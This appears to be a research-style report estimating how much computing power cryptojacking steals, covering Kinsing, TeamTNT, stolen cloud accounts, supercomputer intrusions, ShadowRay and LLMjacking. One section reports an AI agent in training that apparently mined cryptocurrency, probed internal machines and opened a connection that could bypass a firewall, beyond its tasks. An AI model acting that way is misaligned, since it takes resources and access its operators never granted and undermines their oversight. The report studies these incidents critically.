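They put the cost of running the server at about $20 a month before the infection and $130 a month with the miner. They call this an increase of roughly 600%, but it is 550%. Trend Micro's *Probing the Activities of Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency-Mining Groups*, a summary of the same research, describes these figures as electricity costs, but the study treats them as the cost of running the system in the cloud.

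The test covers only one server, and the researchers chose a worst-case pricing plan, in which the bill rises with processor use. A customer who pays a fixed monthly price would still have the slow website but wouldn't pay the extra $110. Thieves usually try to infect all of a victim's servers, so a company billed by processor use could pay extra for each one.

The processor figures are more useful than the bill for measuring stolen computing power. The server had been 87% idle, and the miner took all of the idle capacity and some of what the website needed. A thief who doesn't limit his miner can therefore get most of a lightly used server's capacity, at least until someone complains about the website. That capacity may still be small, because a server that costs $20 a month probably has only a core or two. A thief might need several like it to match one good laptop.

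### Attack counts, beacons and wallets

The published figures for Kinsing don't show how many servers are mining at the same time or how fast they are.

Most figures on Kinsing count attacks. Aqua Security's honeypots recorded an average of eight Kinsing attacks a day, ranging from three to fifty. LevelBlue's *Honeypot Recon* attributes 95% of the attempts to exploit its web honeypots, which were in six places around the world, to three botnets: Mirai, Mozi and Kinsing. Both results show that Kinsing is persistent and searches widely for targets. But attacks on honeypots don't show how often Kinsing succeeds elsewhere, or how many servers it has infected, since one infected server can attack thousands of others in a day.

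Aqua Security extrapolated its headline figure of potentially millions of attacks a day from Shodan's listings. At eight attacks per machine per day, even one million daily attacks would require 125,000 exposed machines. A group that attacks 75 applications could conceivably find that many, but Spahn and colleagues found that most of the container hosts Shodan listed weren't open.

Trend Micro has evidence of successful infections because it can see some infected machines contacting the groups' servers, in messages that security researchers call beacons. From January to August 2021, Fuentes and colleagues counted 25 to 50 beacons a day for Kinsing, or about 750 to 1,550 a month, apparently counting each affected organisation once. The study's text gives more than 2,000 a month for both Kinsing and 8220, while the summary gives at least 1,000, so the higher figure may describe only the busiest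 months. TeamTNT, which was much better known because it boasted on Twitter, averaged about 45 a month.

These figures are good for comparing the groups but less useful for judging size, since Trend Micro sees only part of the internet and an organisation may have one infected server or several hundred. The same organisation could also appear every day for a month.

Wallets would be the best evidence, but Fuentes and colleagues note that some cloud mining groups use private pools, which can hide them. Akamai's *You Had Me at Hi* describes this problem with NoaBot, another Linux botnet. Akamai saw NoaBot attacks from more than 800 IP addresses in 2023, but the miner connected to the operators' own pool, so investigators never saw a wallet.

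A large Kinsing botnet also wouldn't stand out in Monero's total hash rate. If it had 10,000 servers, each as fast as the Core i7 laptop chip that manages 1,700 H/s under RandomX, it would run at 17 MH/s. MiningBoard's dashboard lists a difficulty of about 698 billion, which implies that the whole network runs at roughly 5.8 GH/s. Kinsing would therefore have 0.3% of the total and earn about 1.3 XMR a day. The network's hash rate could easily rise or fall by that much for other reasons. A better estimate would probably have to come from records on the operators' own servers, like those Guardicore obtained for Smominru.

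## TeamTNT and the victim's cloud bill

TeamTNT seems to infect fewer servers than Kinsing, but the cloud login details it steals can let a thief rent new machines at the victim's expense. The security company Sysdig used TeamTNT to estimate that mining costs victims $53 of cloud time for every dollar the thief earns. That is a fair estimate of what the computing would have cost to rent, but the victims' bills probably rose by much less.

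### From open databases to cloud accounts

Lang (2022) recounts TeamTNT's history in *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, written for Sysdig. The group appeared in late 2019 and first installed Monero miners on poorly secured servers running Redis, a database program. It then attacked exposed Docker interfaces, as Kinsing did, and added Kubernetes and AWS, Amazon's cloud service, to its targets in a campaign called Chimaera.

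Lang found very little evidence that TeamTNT is more than one person. Someone who goes by Hildegard, probably a German man, claims to lead it. In November 2021 a Chilean researcher, Germán Fernández, posted screenshots of the control panel for TeamTNT's miners, and Hildegard replied by offering him an account on the server.

TeamTNT announced its retirement around that time, but Lang describes changes to its scripts in 2022, and security companies have since reported its return. These reports are hard to confirm because other thieves copy the group's methods. Sysdig attributed some of the wallets it found to imitators.

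### Renting machines in the victim's name

A program on a cloud server often needs other services in the same account, such as file storage, so the provider supplies the server with credentials for them. Malware on the server can request these credentials too. They often allow little more than opening some files, but if the owner has given them broad permissions, a thief can use them to create new servers, and the provider will charge the owner.

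In 2022 Sysdig saw TeamTNT adapt its scripts to collect credentials in this way. Lang believes the group would want to use the credentials to rent more machines, but he describes no case in which it did.

AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes another thief's campaign, which began on 2 November 2025. The thief had stolen credentials that gave him almost full control of the victims' accounts, and his miners were running within ten minutes of his first login. He set up 14 groups of virtual machines, each starting with 20 machines and able to grow to 999. That makes 280 machines at first and nearly 14,000 at most, though an account's limits would normally stop the growth much sooner.

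The container package that held the thief's miner had more than 100,000 downloads, but there may have been far fewer victims. The thief sometimes created more than 50 clusters of containers in one attack, and AWS's example requests ten containers at a time. If every container downloaded its own copy, one victim could account for 500 downloads, and 200 such victims could account for 100,000. AWS doesn't say how many customers the thief attacked.

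A new machine rented through a stolen account is worth more to a thief than a hijacked one, because it has no rival's miner on it and no website that might slow down and alert the owner. The thief can also choose its hardware. Hijacked servers seldom have graphics cards, but Microsoft finds that thieves with stolen accounts often rent machines with Nvidia's T4, V100 and A100 cards, which are built for data centres. In February 2023 an A100 could compute 175 million hashes per second for EthereumPoW, a currency mined on graphics cards, which was seven times as many as a T4. A count of rented machines should therefore be a much better guide to computing power than a count of infected hosts, for as long as the machines keep running.

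### How Sysdig reached 53 to 1

Sysdig's researchers collected TeamTNT's malware from honeypots and public collections. They extracted ten Monero wallets from it, and these had received about 40 XMR, worth about $8,100 at prices from around April 2022. They then tested the cost of mining on AWS virtual machines in many configurations and found a median of roughly $11,000 per XMR.

- 40 XMR × $11,000 = $440,000
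- Lang's published total is $430,000, so the wallets probably held closer to 39 XMR
- $430,000 ÷ $8,100 = 53

Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022) presents the same result as $1 of profit for every $53 on the victim's bill.

Lang multiplied the same number of coins by $11,000 to get the cost and by about $207 to get the income, so the number of coins cancels out and the ratio is just $11,000 divided by $207. The ratio would have been the same for anyone who mined Monero on those AWS machines that month, so it isn't evidence of how TeamTNT worked.

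Undiscovered wallets would therefore raise both totals but leave the ratio unchanged. Sysdig probably missed some, because TeamTNT had begun routing its miners through a proxy.

The 40 XMR can also be used to estimate the group's computing power. At the difficulty on MiningBoard's dashboard, which is probably higher than any TeamTNT faced, the Core i7 laptop chip needs about 22 years to mine one XMR and about 870 years to mine 40. Mining 40 XMR in the two and a half years from late 2019 to April 2022 would therefore have taken at most 350 such laptops. Yet TeamTNT allegedly broke into more than 10,000 machines in the Chimaera campaign alone. Either most of these machines mined very little, or most of the coins went to wallets that Sysdig didn't find.

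### What the victims probably paid

TeamTNT would have added the full $430,000 to customers' bills only if it had rented new machines on their accounts for all of its mining. Its best-documented attacks were on servers that were already running. Most cloud customers pay a fixed hourly price for a virtual machine whether it is busy or idle, so a miner on such a machine adds nothing to the bill.

Some customers, however, pay by processor use, as Fuentes and colleagues did for their test server, and some companies set their systems to add machines automatically when the load rises, which a miner could trigger. If a tenth of TeamTNT's mining ran on machines that wouldn't otherwise have been on, the extra charges would have been $43,000, or about $5 for every dollar mined. The tenth is a guess, and Lang's analysis provides no way to improve on it.

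The $11,000 per coin may be too high. Lang found that a machine's hourly price rises roughly in proportion to its processor cores, so a larger machine mines faster at about the same cost per coin. Extra memory or storage raises the price but has little effect on mining. A thief who chooses what to rent can skip these extras and avoid using up the victim's limits on them. Lang also doesn't say which prices he used. If they were standard hourly rates, many large customers would have paid less, because they get discounts for committing to a certain amount of use. At half price the ratio would be about 27 to 1.

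Coins that TeamTNT mined in its first months took less work than coins mined in 2022 because the block reward was larger. If the reward was about 2.1 XMR at the end of 2019, as estimated earlier for Smominru, mining one coin then took less than a third of the work it would have taken in mid-2022 at the same difficulty. Applying the 2022 cost to all the coins therefore overstates the total, by an amount that depends on when TeamTNT mined them.

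An actual bill gives some support to the 53 to 1 figure. Tom's Hardware's *$45,000 AWS Crypto-Mining Hack Generates $800 of Monero* describes an AWS customer who complained publicly in December 2021. The bill was about 56 times the value of the Monero mined. The thief ran up new charges, so the main objection to Sysdig's total doesn't apply. This is only one case, but it suggests that the figure was about right for Monero mined on machines rented in a victim's name around that time.

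The 53-to-1 ratio reflects the economics of mining as much as the theft. Mining Monero on ordinary cloud processors was very expensive, so a thief made only $1 from every $53 worth of rented computing. A thief with a better use for the computing would have lost less of its value, and his income would be a poor guide to how much he stole.

### Charles Parks and the training company

The best official figures come from a fraud case that involved no break-in. Charles Parks, of Omaha, Nebraska, opened many accounts with two large cloud providers under various names and companies, mined cryptocurrency on their machines and didn't pay. According to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, he obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing between January and August 2021 and mined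 nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

That makes a ratio of just over 3.5 to 1, a fifteenth of Sysdig's. The choice of currency probably explains most of the difference. Parks mined Ether and Litecoin as well as Monero. In 2021 people mined Ether on graphics cards, which Lang says would be more lucrative than mining on processors. Prosecutors haven't published how much Parks earned from each currency. Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022, so a thief who used the same machines today would probably earn less.

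Parks's case shows how much computing one person could get from cloud providers. His $3.5 million over eight months comes to about $440,000 a month, slightly more than Sysdig's total for everything in TeamTNT's known wallets. The $3.5 million is presumably what the providers would have charged, and running the machines cost them less.

### The arrest in Ukraine

In January 2024 Ukrainian police arrested a 29-year-old man in Mykolaiv on suspicion of mining cryptocurrency on other people's cloud accounts. The arrest followed months of work by the Ukrainian authorities, a cloud provider and Europol, the European Union's police agency, according to a Europol statement reproduced in a Council of Europe digest. Europol's full release, reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024), says the suspect made more than $2 million from mining and mentions "huge cloud bills" for the account holders. It doesn't appear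 to total those bills, so there is no official ratio of bills to income to compare with Parks's.

| Case | Value mined | Value of the computing | Ratio | Source of the computing figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeamTNT, to 2022 | $8,100 | $430,000 | 53 | Sysdig's test of mining costs |
| AWS customer, December 2021 | $800 | $45,000 | 56 | The customer's bill |
| Charles Parks, 2021 | Nearly $1 million | Over $3.5 million | Over 3.5 | Prosecutors |
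| Ukrainian suspect, from 2021 | Over $2 million | Not published | Unknown | None |

The Record reports a police claim that the suspect used more than a million virtual computers. The police or the provider probably counted every machine he created by script, including replacements for those he lost. A million machines can't have run for the full two years, because each would have earned him only about $2. OCCRP's *Ukrainian Police Arrest Cryptojacking Hacker* (2024) gives the police figure of 1,500 hacked accounts, which would mean nearly 700 machines per account.

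The two known ratios can be used to guess roughly how many of the million machines were mining at once. At Parks's 3.5 to 1, the suspect's $2 million would have required $7 million of computing, or $7 per machine. If each machine cost $130 a month, as Fuentes and colleagues' server did while running a miner, $7 would have paid for about 39 hours. Spread over two years, that is an average of about 2,200 machines running at any moment. At 53 to 1, the average would be about 34,000, or 3% of the million.

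All this is based on allegations. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Behind $2 Million Cryptocurrency Mining Scheme Arrested in Ukraine* dates the scheme's start to 2021 and reports an arrest, not a conviction.

### How often intruders mine

Google's newest figures on break-ins to its customers' cloud accounts, in Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026), cover the second half of 2025. Like JPCERT/CC, Google saw miners appear about two days after the React2Shell announcement. Intruders got in through vulnerable software in 44.5% of cases and through weak or missing credentials in 27.2%. In the first half of the year, weak or missing credentials had accounted for 47.1%, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H2 2025* (2025). A software flaw usually gives the thief a single server, and he has to find credentials on it before he can rent more.

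The latest figure for the share of intrusions made for mining is from the first half of 2024. Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report 10 Is Out* (2024) quotes Google's finding that it was nearly 59%. The comparable figure for 2021 was 86%, according to ITPro's *Hacked Google Cloud Platform instances are riddled with cryptominers* (2021). On 58% of the machines hacked that year, the miner was in place within 22 seconds of the break-in, so Google concluded that scripts had installed it.

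The drop from 86% to 59% may be real, or Google may have changed how it selects or classifies cases. Mining's share depends heavily on the kind of case counted. For the second half of 2025, Google lists what intruders wanted in cloud break-ins investigated by Mandiant, its incident-response business. Data theft accounts for 73%, and the list has no category for mining. A company is more likely to hire investigators when someone has taken its data than when it finds a miner it can delete.

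### Quotas as a limit on theft

Cloud providers limit how much each customer can rent, usually with a separate limit, or quota, for each region and type of machine. In *Cloud shadows* (2025), Pranavahebbar of Microsoft advises customers to treat a quota as a credit limit. On Microsoft's cloud, Azure, the quota for some machines with graphics cards starts at zero, so a thief who steals a student's account may be unable to rent any.

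A large company's account can be worth far more to thieves, because the company has already persuaded the provider to raise its limits. The intruder in AWS's account checked the quotas before he created anything and later rented individual machines to use up whatever remained. Microsoft has seen thieves exhaust the available processor cores in one region after another.

A thief who wants more than the existing quota has to ask the provider for it. Providers review these requests, and some require a support ticket, so an employee may look at the account. Microsoft has found requests made up to a month before the thief created the machines, which could have given an alert owner weeks of warning.

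Pranavahebbar describes one intruder who used his machines to send spam and guess passwords instead of mining. He asked Microsoft to raise one of his quotas to 960 cores. His first group of machines lasted less than three hours, and a second group, created through a guest account he had added, lasted a full day. Even if he had used all 960 cores for three hours, he would have got 2,880 core-hours, as much as a four-core computer provides in a month. Using them all for the full day would have given him as much as that computer provides in eight months.

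Parks got around the limits by lying to the providers that set them. He told one that he was building an online training company for 10,000 students, and the providers gave him higher service levels. When they asked about his unusual use and unpaid balances, he put them off. *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Case*, the same U.S. Attorney's Office's announcement of his guilty plea, adds that the providers let him defer payment. A provider's review depends on how well the reviewer checks the customer's story, and Parks kept his going for eight months.

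### Spending alerts and provider checks

Customers can ask for an alert when their spending passes a set amount. Alerts help most on small accounts, where a few hundred extra dollars stand out. But an alert comes only after the thief has run up charges, and somebody still has to read it and shut down the machines. The intruder in the AWS case had switched on a setting that protects machines from accidental deletion, so the owner had to turn it off before deleting them.

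Providers can also look for the theft themselves, and the thief's speed makes it easier to detect. Ten machines running for a year do as much computing as 3,650 running for a day, but a thief expects to lose the account soon, so he rents as many as he can at once. In one case Microsoft describes, a thief created all his machines within three hours, moving from region to region in a regular pattern. The user accounts he had stolen had never created a machine before, and nobody had previously rented graphics cards in that environment.

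AWS noticed the 2025 campaign against its customers when engineers saw similar methods in several accounts, a comparison no single customer could have made. Its monitoring also flagged logins from unusual places and connections to mining pools. Microsoft considers any contact with a mining pool a strong sign of a break-in. TechRadar's *Microsoft bans cryptomining in Azure* reports that customers may not mine there without written approval. A provider with such a rule can act on a miner without first working out who installed it.

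These checks limit a theft but often don't prevent a large bill. Microsoft has seen mining attacks that cost customers more than $300,000 in computing fees. According to SC Media's *USAID subjected to cryptojacking, documents reveal*, the US foreign aid agency incurred nearly $500,000 in Azure charges after someone guessed the password to an administrator account in a test environment. Microsoft discovered the intrusion, but by then the charges exceeded Sysdig's estimate for all of TeamTNT's known mining.

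AWS and other providers sometimes waive charges from cryptojacking, according to Tom's Hardware, though the customer with the $45,000 bill waited 27 hours for a first call and then had to wait for a review. A provider that waives the bill bears the loss, which gives it its own reason to find miners early.

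## Hijacked supercomputers and AI clusters

Quotas limit how much hardware a thief can rent through a stolen cloud account. An intruder in a supercomputer or an AI cluster doesn't face that limit, because the owner has already put thousands of processors or graphics cards in one place. Intruders got into machines like these in 2020 and again from 2023 onwards. The evidence that they had access is good, but there is much less evidence of how much they mined, and the operators of the best-known supercomputers never confirmed any mining.

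### The closures of May 2020

A supercomputer consists of many fairly ordinary computers joined by a very fast network. Researchers connect to a few entry machines, called login nodes, and submit jobs to a queue. On 11 May 2020 the team behind ARCHER, the main academic supercomputer in the United Kingdom, disabled access because of a "security exploitation" on its login nodes. ARCHER was at the University of Edinburgh and had 118,080 processor cores, according to SecurityWeek's *Access to UK Supercomputer Suspended Following Cyberattack* (2020).

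Other centres closed within days. TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs* lists three systems at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany and one at the Technical University in Dresden. bwHPC's *IT security incident*, a notice to users in the state of Baden-Württemberg, lists five more.

The intruders moved between centres with stolen logins. *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) explains that this worked so well because researchers usually start on a small local machine and work up to bigger ones, and heavy users keep accounts on as many as they can. Davenport led the response at the University of Bath, whose small local machine, Balena, had about 3,000 cores. ARCHER's operators heard about the attack indirectly, from the British staff of Cray, the manufacturer, who had heard from Cray's German staff, who had heard from Jülich.

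A closure didn't always mean a break-in. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record that Isambard, a regional machine in Britain, went offline although its operators had no evidence of a break-in. RHRK, the computing centre in Kaiserslautern, called its shutdown a precaution, but its notice to users, *World-wide attack on HPC infrastructure*, lists its cluster among the compromised systems. GWDG, the centre in Göttingen, looked for traces of the attack, found none and stayed open, according to its notice to users, *Information*.

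The dates in the table come from SecurityWeek, Davenport, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS, 2020), the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich (LRZ, *Supercomputers offline across Europe*, 2020) and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2020).

| System | Closed to users in 2020 | Operator's position on mining |
|---|---|---|
| ARCHER, Edinburgh | From 11 May | Denied it |
| Balena, Bath | 13 to 22 May | Incident commander doubted it |
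| CSCS, Switzerland | 14 May to about 27 May | Cause still under investigation |
| SuperMUC-NG, near Munich | Mid-May to at least 1 June | An unproven hypothesis |
| ForHLR II and bwUniCluster 2.0, Karlsruhe | Mid-May to mid-June | Not mentioned in the notice to users |

Balena's users lost up to 648,000 core-hours during the nine days it was offline. Users of ARCHER and SuperMUC-NG lost less computing time than they would have in a full shutdown of the same length, because both systems kept running jobs that had already been submitted.

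Service also came back with restrictions. LRZ planned to admit users only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., so that staff could watch the systems more closely. In Karlsruhe, users at first couldn't log in with the stored keys that many of them relied on (Buchmüller and Raffeiner, 2020, *bwHPC Newsletter 2020 02*). KIT lifted the last restrictions in August, when it introduced a second login step.

### The evidence of mining

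The reports of mining first came from the security team of EGI, the European Grid Infrastructure, a federation of research computing centres. The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020) quotes the team's warning that a group was "targeting academic data centers for CPU mining purposes". According to Infosecurity Magazine, the warning covered two incidents that might have been related. CloudSEK's *Malicious crypto miners compromise academic data centers* (2020) adds that the intruders used some machines to mine Monero and others as proxies, and that the victims were in China, Europe and North America.

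EGI (2020) was more cautious in a statement of 20 May, writing that mining malware had affected the computing facilities "in some instances" and that it had no evidence of any effect on its own federation's centres. So somebody mined on academic machines that spring, but none of these accounts links the miners to a named supercomputer.

The operators who commented on mining either denied it or doubted it. Edinburgh's spokesman called the reports about ARCHER incorrect, and The Block amended its article. LRZ's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, said someone had manipulated his centre's systems, but mining was only a hypothesis. His staff monitored the machines constantly and would have noticed a sudden rise in power consumption. That is a good argument against large-scale mining. It is weaker against a miner on a few login nodes, which would hardly change the power consumption of a machine with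 around 300,000 cores, or against one that took the place of a research job and used the power that job would have used.

Davenport thought the mining might be camouflage for something else. Another British centre had sent his team descriptions of two programs its intruder had left behind, neither of which was a miner. One gave the intruder full control of a machine, and the other probably altered log files. Kaiserslautern's centre asked administrators to look for a hidden file with the same name as the first program, so the same intruder had probably been in both countries. Six years later, Davenport says, the people who ran these systems still haven't learned how the intruder gained full control.

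The press may also have reported separate attacks as one. *Kobalos appeared in the wild*, a copy of research by the security company ESET, describes three waves of attacks on research computing between late 2019 and mid-2020, and links only the second to mining. The first used malware called Kobalos, which had no known link to miners, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Security researchers discover malware targeting supercomputers*. ESET couldn't establish whether the waves were connected, though some of the same internet addresses appeared in more than one. Separate attacks would explain why EGI's team found miners in some places while Edinburgh found none. Kranzlmüller also said the first break-ins dated from the beginning of the year, months before anyone closed a system.

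### What a supercomputer could have mined

Complete control of a machine like ARCHER would have been very valuable to a miner. ARCHER had been in service since 2013, so the old Core i3 in the RandomX project's benchmarks is a reasonable proxy for its processors. The i3 has two cores and reached 510 H/s, or 255 H/s per core.

- 118,080 cores × 255 H/s = 30.1 MH/s
- 30.1 MH/s ÷ 1,700 H/s = about 17,700 Core i7 laptops

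In January 2018, Smominru's half a million hosts did as much work as about 28,000 of the same i3 laptops, so ARCHER alone could have provided nearly two thirds as much computing power. This estimate is crude because ARCHER's server processors may have been faster or slower per core than the i3.

Nothing suggests that an intruder came close to using a whole machine. The login nodes are only a small part of a supercomputer. A thief with an ordinary stolen account has to submit mining jobs to the queue, and those jobs use up the real owner's allowance and appear in the usage records. Bath also limited each job to a week. An intruder with full control might have bypassed the queue, but would then have had to keep thousands of processors busy without anyone asking why.

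Mining would also have wasted a supercomputer's most expensive feature, the fast network between its processors, because processors can mine without exchanging results.

### ShadowRay

AI clusters have a weakness similar to that of the exposed Docker servers that Kinsing attacks. Ray is a free program for spreading AI work over many machines. Its users submit jobs through a control interface that doesn't require a password, because Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, expects customers to run it inside a protected network. If an owner leaves the interface open to the internet, strangers can run jobs on the owner's hardware. Anyscale considers the lack of a password a feature and disputes that it is a security flaw. Many security scanners skip disputed flaws, so owners often got no warning.

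In March 2024 Oligo Security, which sells protection for systems of this kind, reported that thieves had been exploiting open Ray clusters in a campaign it called ShadowRay. It had found hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines, most of which had graphics cards. The open interface that let the thieves in also showed a history of submitted jobs, so Oligo could see the thieves' commands, miners and connections to mining pools.

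Oligo says the attackers had at least seven months to use the hardware. The oldest trace, from 5 September 2023, shows remote access. The first miner that Oligo noticed had been installed on 21 February 2024, so its evidence of mining covers only about a month. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024, but it relies on Oligo's research, so it isn't independent confirmation.

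The most quoted figure is Oligo's estimate that the potentially compromised machines and computing power were worth almost a billion dollars. Oligo doesn't explain the calculation, but it mentions that the most expensive machines with graphics cards cost $858,480 a year on AWS. A billion dollars would rent about 1,165 of those for a year. The estimate is the value of hardware the thieves might have reached, so it doesn't measure how much they mined.

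Oligo found one of the thieves' miners ranked 148th out of 3,216 in a Zephyr mining pool, which is better evidence that they were earning money. But the ranking can't be converted into a hash rate without knowing the other miners' hash rates. Zephyr uses Monero's RandomX algorithm, so the coins probably came from the clusters' CPUs, not their GPUs.

### The second campaign

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a new group that was exploiting the same weakness in November 2025. The group called itself IronErn440 and may have been active since September 2024. Lumelsky and Elbaz, researchers at Oligo, found the campaign after noticing that some of their customers used Ray.

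Lumelsky and Elbaz write that more than 200,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet (elsewhere they give 230,000), compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The count comes from Shodan and doesn't measure the size of the botnet. Most of the container hosts on Shodan's lists had turned out to be closed, and some of the exposed Ray servers were honeypots. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed that some of the servers were vulnerable or already compromised, but they don't say how many.

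The thieves' software counted a cluster's processors and took 60% of them, which left the owner enough to work with and made the theft less obvious. On one compromised cluster of over a thousand machines, the mining programs ran at full speed on about 60% of the machines.

Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rental price of the cluster at more than $3 million a year, and at one point mention $4 million. For a thousand machines, that is 34 to 46 cents per machine per hour, roughly twice what Fuentes and colleagues' small server cost while it was mining. Lumelsky and Elbaz say a single A100 graphics card rents for $3 to $4 an hour. At those prices, $4 million would rent at most about 150 A100s for a year, so most of the machines in this cluster can't have had one.

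If each machine had eight cores like the four in the Core i7 laptop, the stolen 60% would have mined at about 2 MH/s, as fast as 1,200 of those laptops. Eight cores is a guess, although the thieves did raise their minimum from four cores to eight at some point. A rate of 2 MH/s would be very high for one break-in, and more than three times the most that TeamTNT's known wallets could account for.

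Wallet data could have replaced this guess with a measurement, but Lumelsky and Elbaz don't give a total or a hash rate. They publish one of the group's Monero addresses and mention regular payouts from the pool. They also report that the group reached first place in another pool, which had just over 100 registered miners.

The thieves stored their software on GitLab, a site where programmers share code, and infected machines checked it for updates every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the account on 5 November after Oligo reported it. Five days later the group was using GitHub, a similar site. GitHub blocked the group on 17 November, but it had a new account within two hours. The bans did little to hinder the operators, as with the bans on Smominru's wallets.

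A security company reported the theft in each campaign, and neither account describes an owner who had already noticed. Lumelsky and Elbaz saw compromised clusters with 99% processor use, which should have been conspicuous, but heavy use is expected on an AI cluster.

### Graphics cards and ordinary processors

Thieves who hijack AI clusters may often mine without using the graphics cards, although reports give the impression that they use them. Monero is designed for ordinary processors, so a thief who installs the usual Monero miner on a machine with eight A100s may be using only the processor. The income in the thief's Monero wallet would then be the same as if the machine had no graphics cards.

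To make money from the cards, the thief needs another miner and another currency. Both groups seem to have tried this. Oligo found NBMiner, a program for graphics cards, in the first campaign. In the second, the thieves switched partway through to Rigel, another graphics-card miner, and used a pool for the currency Zano. Since Ethereum stopped using miners in 2022, currencies like Zano, which are much smaller than Ethereum, have been the main option left for mining on graphics cards.

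The evidence for mining on A100s in particular is weaker. Lumelsky and Elbaz show a machine with 23.9 gigabytes of graphics memory in use while Ray's dashboard reported no activity on the card. They take this as a sign of a hidden miner, and it could be, since Ray's dashboard may not count work started outside Ray. But an AI model that the owner had loaded and wasn't using would produce the same reading.

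So far, stolen graphics cards are much harder to measure than stolen processors. Hash rates for different cryptocurrencies can't be added together, and neither of Oligo's accounts gives the earnings from any of the coins. Counting AI software doesn't help much either, because some of it can run on machines without graphics cards. For example, thieves attacked servers running Langflow in 2026, but Langflow is a tool for building AI applications and can send its requests to a model on another machine.

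On some clusters, the intruders could also read the owners' AI models, training data and source code, and one machine gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of such material. According to Oligo's two accounts, the intruders mined cryptocurrency, stole passwords and flooded other sites with traffic. Neither account describes anyone using the clusters to train or run an AI model.

### An AI agent that mined during training

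*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a case with no apparent thief. The team was training ROME, an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and using software tools). ROME has 30 billion parameters, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. In this stage of training, called reinforcement learning, ROME repeatedly attempted tasks in test environments that were meant to be isolated, and the training strengthened whatever had led to success.

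Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or a break-in. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the team compared their times with its own records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code, and the logs showed ROME starting the steps that led to it. None of ROME's tasks required this activity, which in one episode also included opening a connection to an outside machine that could have let someone there get past the firewall.

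The team says that ROME diverted graphics cards from training to mining and that this raised costs. In describing the incident, the team doesn't say how many cards ROME used, for how long, or which currency it mined. The team also doesn't mention a wallet, so it's unclear whether ROME earned any coins or who would have received them. The account is based entirely on the team's reading of its own logs.

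The explanation is also uncertain. The team believes the behaviour emerged from reinforcement learning, as a side effect of letting the agent use tools freely. But ROME may instead have run code that already contained a miner. The team drew some of its training tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and thieves hide miners in public software. The logs would then show ROME starting the steps that led to mining, even though nothing in its training had favoured mining. The team says it checked its training data for security problems, but its description of the incident doesn't rule out a hidden miner.

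If the account is right, computing power can be diverted without a thief. ROME's network traffic revealed what it was doing. The team writes that the first signal didn't come from its training measurements, which may mean that little computing power was diverted.

### Stealing access to AI models

A thief can use an AI model without stealing any hardware. Companies such as OpenAI run models on their own machines and sell access over the internet. Each customer gets a secret token that its programs send with every request, and the provider charges the customer for every request that includes it. A thief who copies the token can send his own requests, or sell the access to other people, at the customer's expense. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs).

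Oligo found OpenAI tokens on machines in the first ShadowRay campaign, along with tokens for several other services. It warned that thieves could use them to drain the owners' credit, and reported them to OpenAI. It didn't say that anyone had used them.

For a thief who only wants answers from a model, a stolen access token is much more convenient than a botnet, because the provider has already done the difficult work of getting a large model to run quickly on suitable hardware. The machine that holds the token can be old and slow, so one of Smominru's worst servers would have been as good a place to find one as a cluster of A100s.

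The thief also gives up a lot of control. He can use only the models the provider offers, under the provider's rules and spending limits, and the provider can see his requests. He can't use the token to train his own model from scratch or to run a stolen one. The token's owner can end the theft at once by cancelling the token.

Estimates of the computing power stolen by miners shouldn't include LLMjacking. The thief never controls the processors, and the customer's bill depends on the provider's prices as well as on how much computing the requests needed.

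## How victims and defenders noticed the load

The computing power a thief gets from a hijacked machine depends on the machine's speed and on the dwell time (the time between infection and discovery or removal). In published cases the dwell time ranges from hours to, probably, months, and some malware spread for years before anyone analysed it properly. The extra load on the processor seldom exposed the mining software.

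### Slow machines and busy processors

*STRIKE* (2026), a survey of cybercrime, reports that cryptojacking often goes unnoticed for long periods, although it lists unusual processor activity on an idle system as a common sign. Mining ought to be easy to notice when it slows a website, as it did on Fuentes and colleagues' test server.

The best example of owners noticing the load is perfctl, malware that mines Monero on Linux servers. Aqua Security's *perfctl* reports that after recording an attack on a honeypot, the company's researchers looked for earlier analyses of the malware. They found none, but they found complaints on Reddit, Stack Overflow and many smaller forums, in languages from Spanish to Korean, from people who couldn't get rid of the miner draining their servers. Assaf Morag, Aqua's chief researcher, told Dark Reading that such posts went back three or four years, perhaps longer,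 and that "people can't kill it because it keeps hiding itself".

perfctl stops mining when somebody logs in and resumes when the server is idle. It also replaces some of the server's standard tools, including the one that lists which programs are using the processor, with versions that hide its activity. An administrator who logs in to find out why the server is slow will therefore see a machine that looks normal.

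Help Net Security's *Linux systems targeted with stealthy “Perfctl” cryptomining malware* (2024) reports that some affected users noticed that the mining stopped when they logged in. They must have measured the load while nobody was logged in, perhaps with a monitoring service on another machine or a cloud provider's usage graph. The load exposed the miner in these cases, but it didn't show the owners which malware they had or how to remove it. Aqua doesn't report how long any single server was infected. The three or four years are the age of the malware, and each victim may have had it for much less time.

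Heat and fan noise are useful signs only to someone near the machine, and most servers have nobody nearby. Some home users have probably found a miner this way, but they have little reason to publish a dated account of it.

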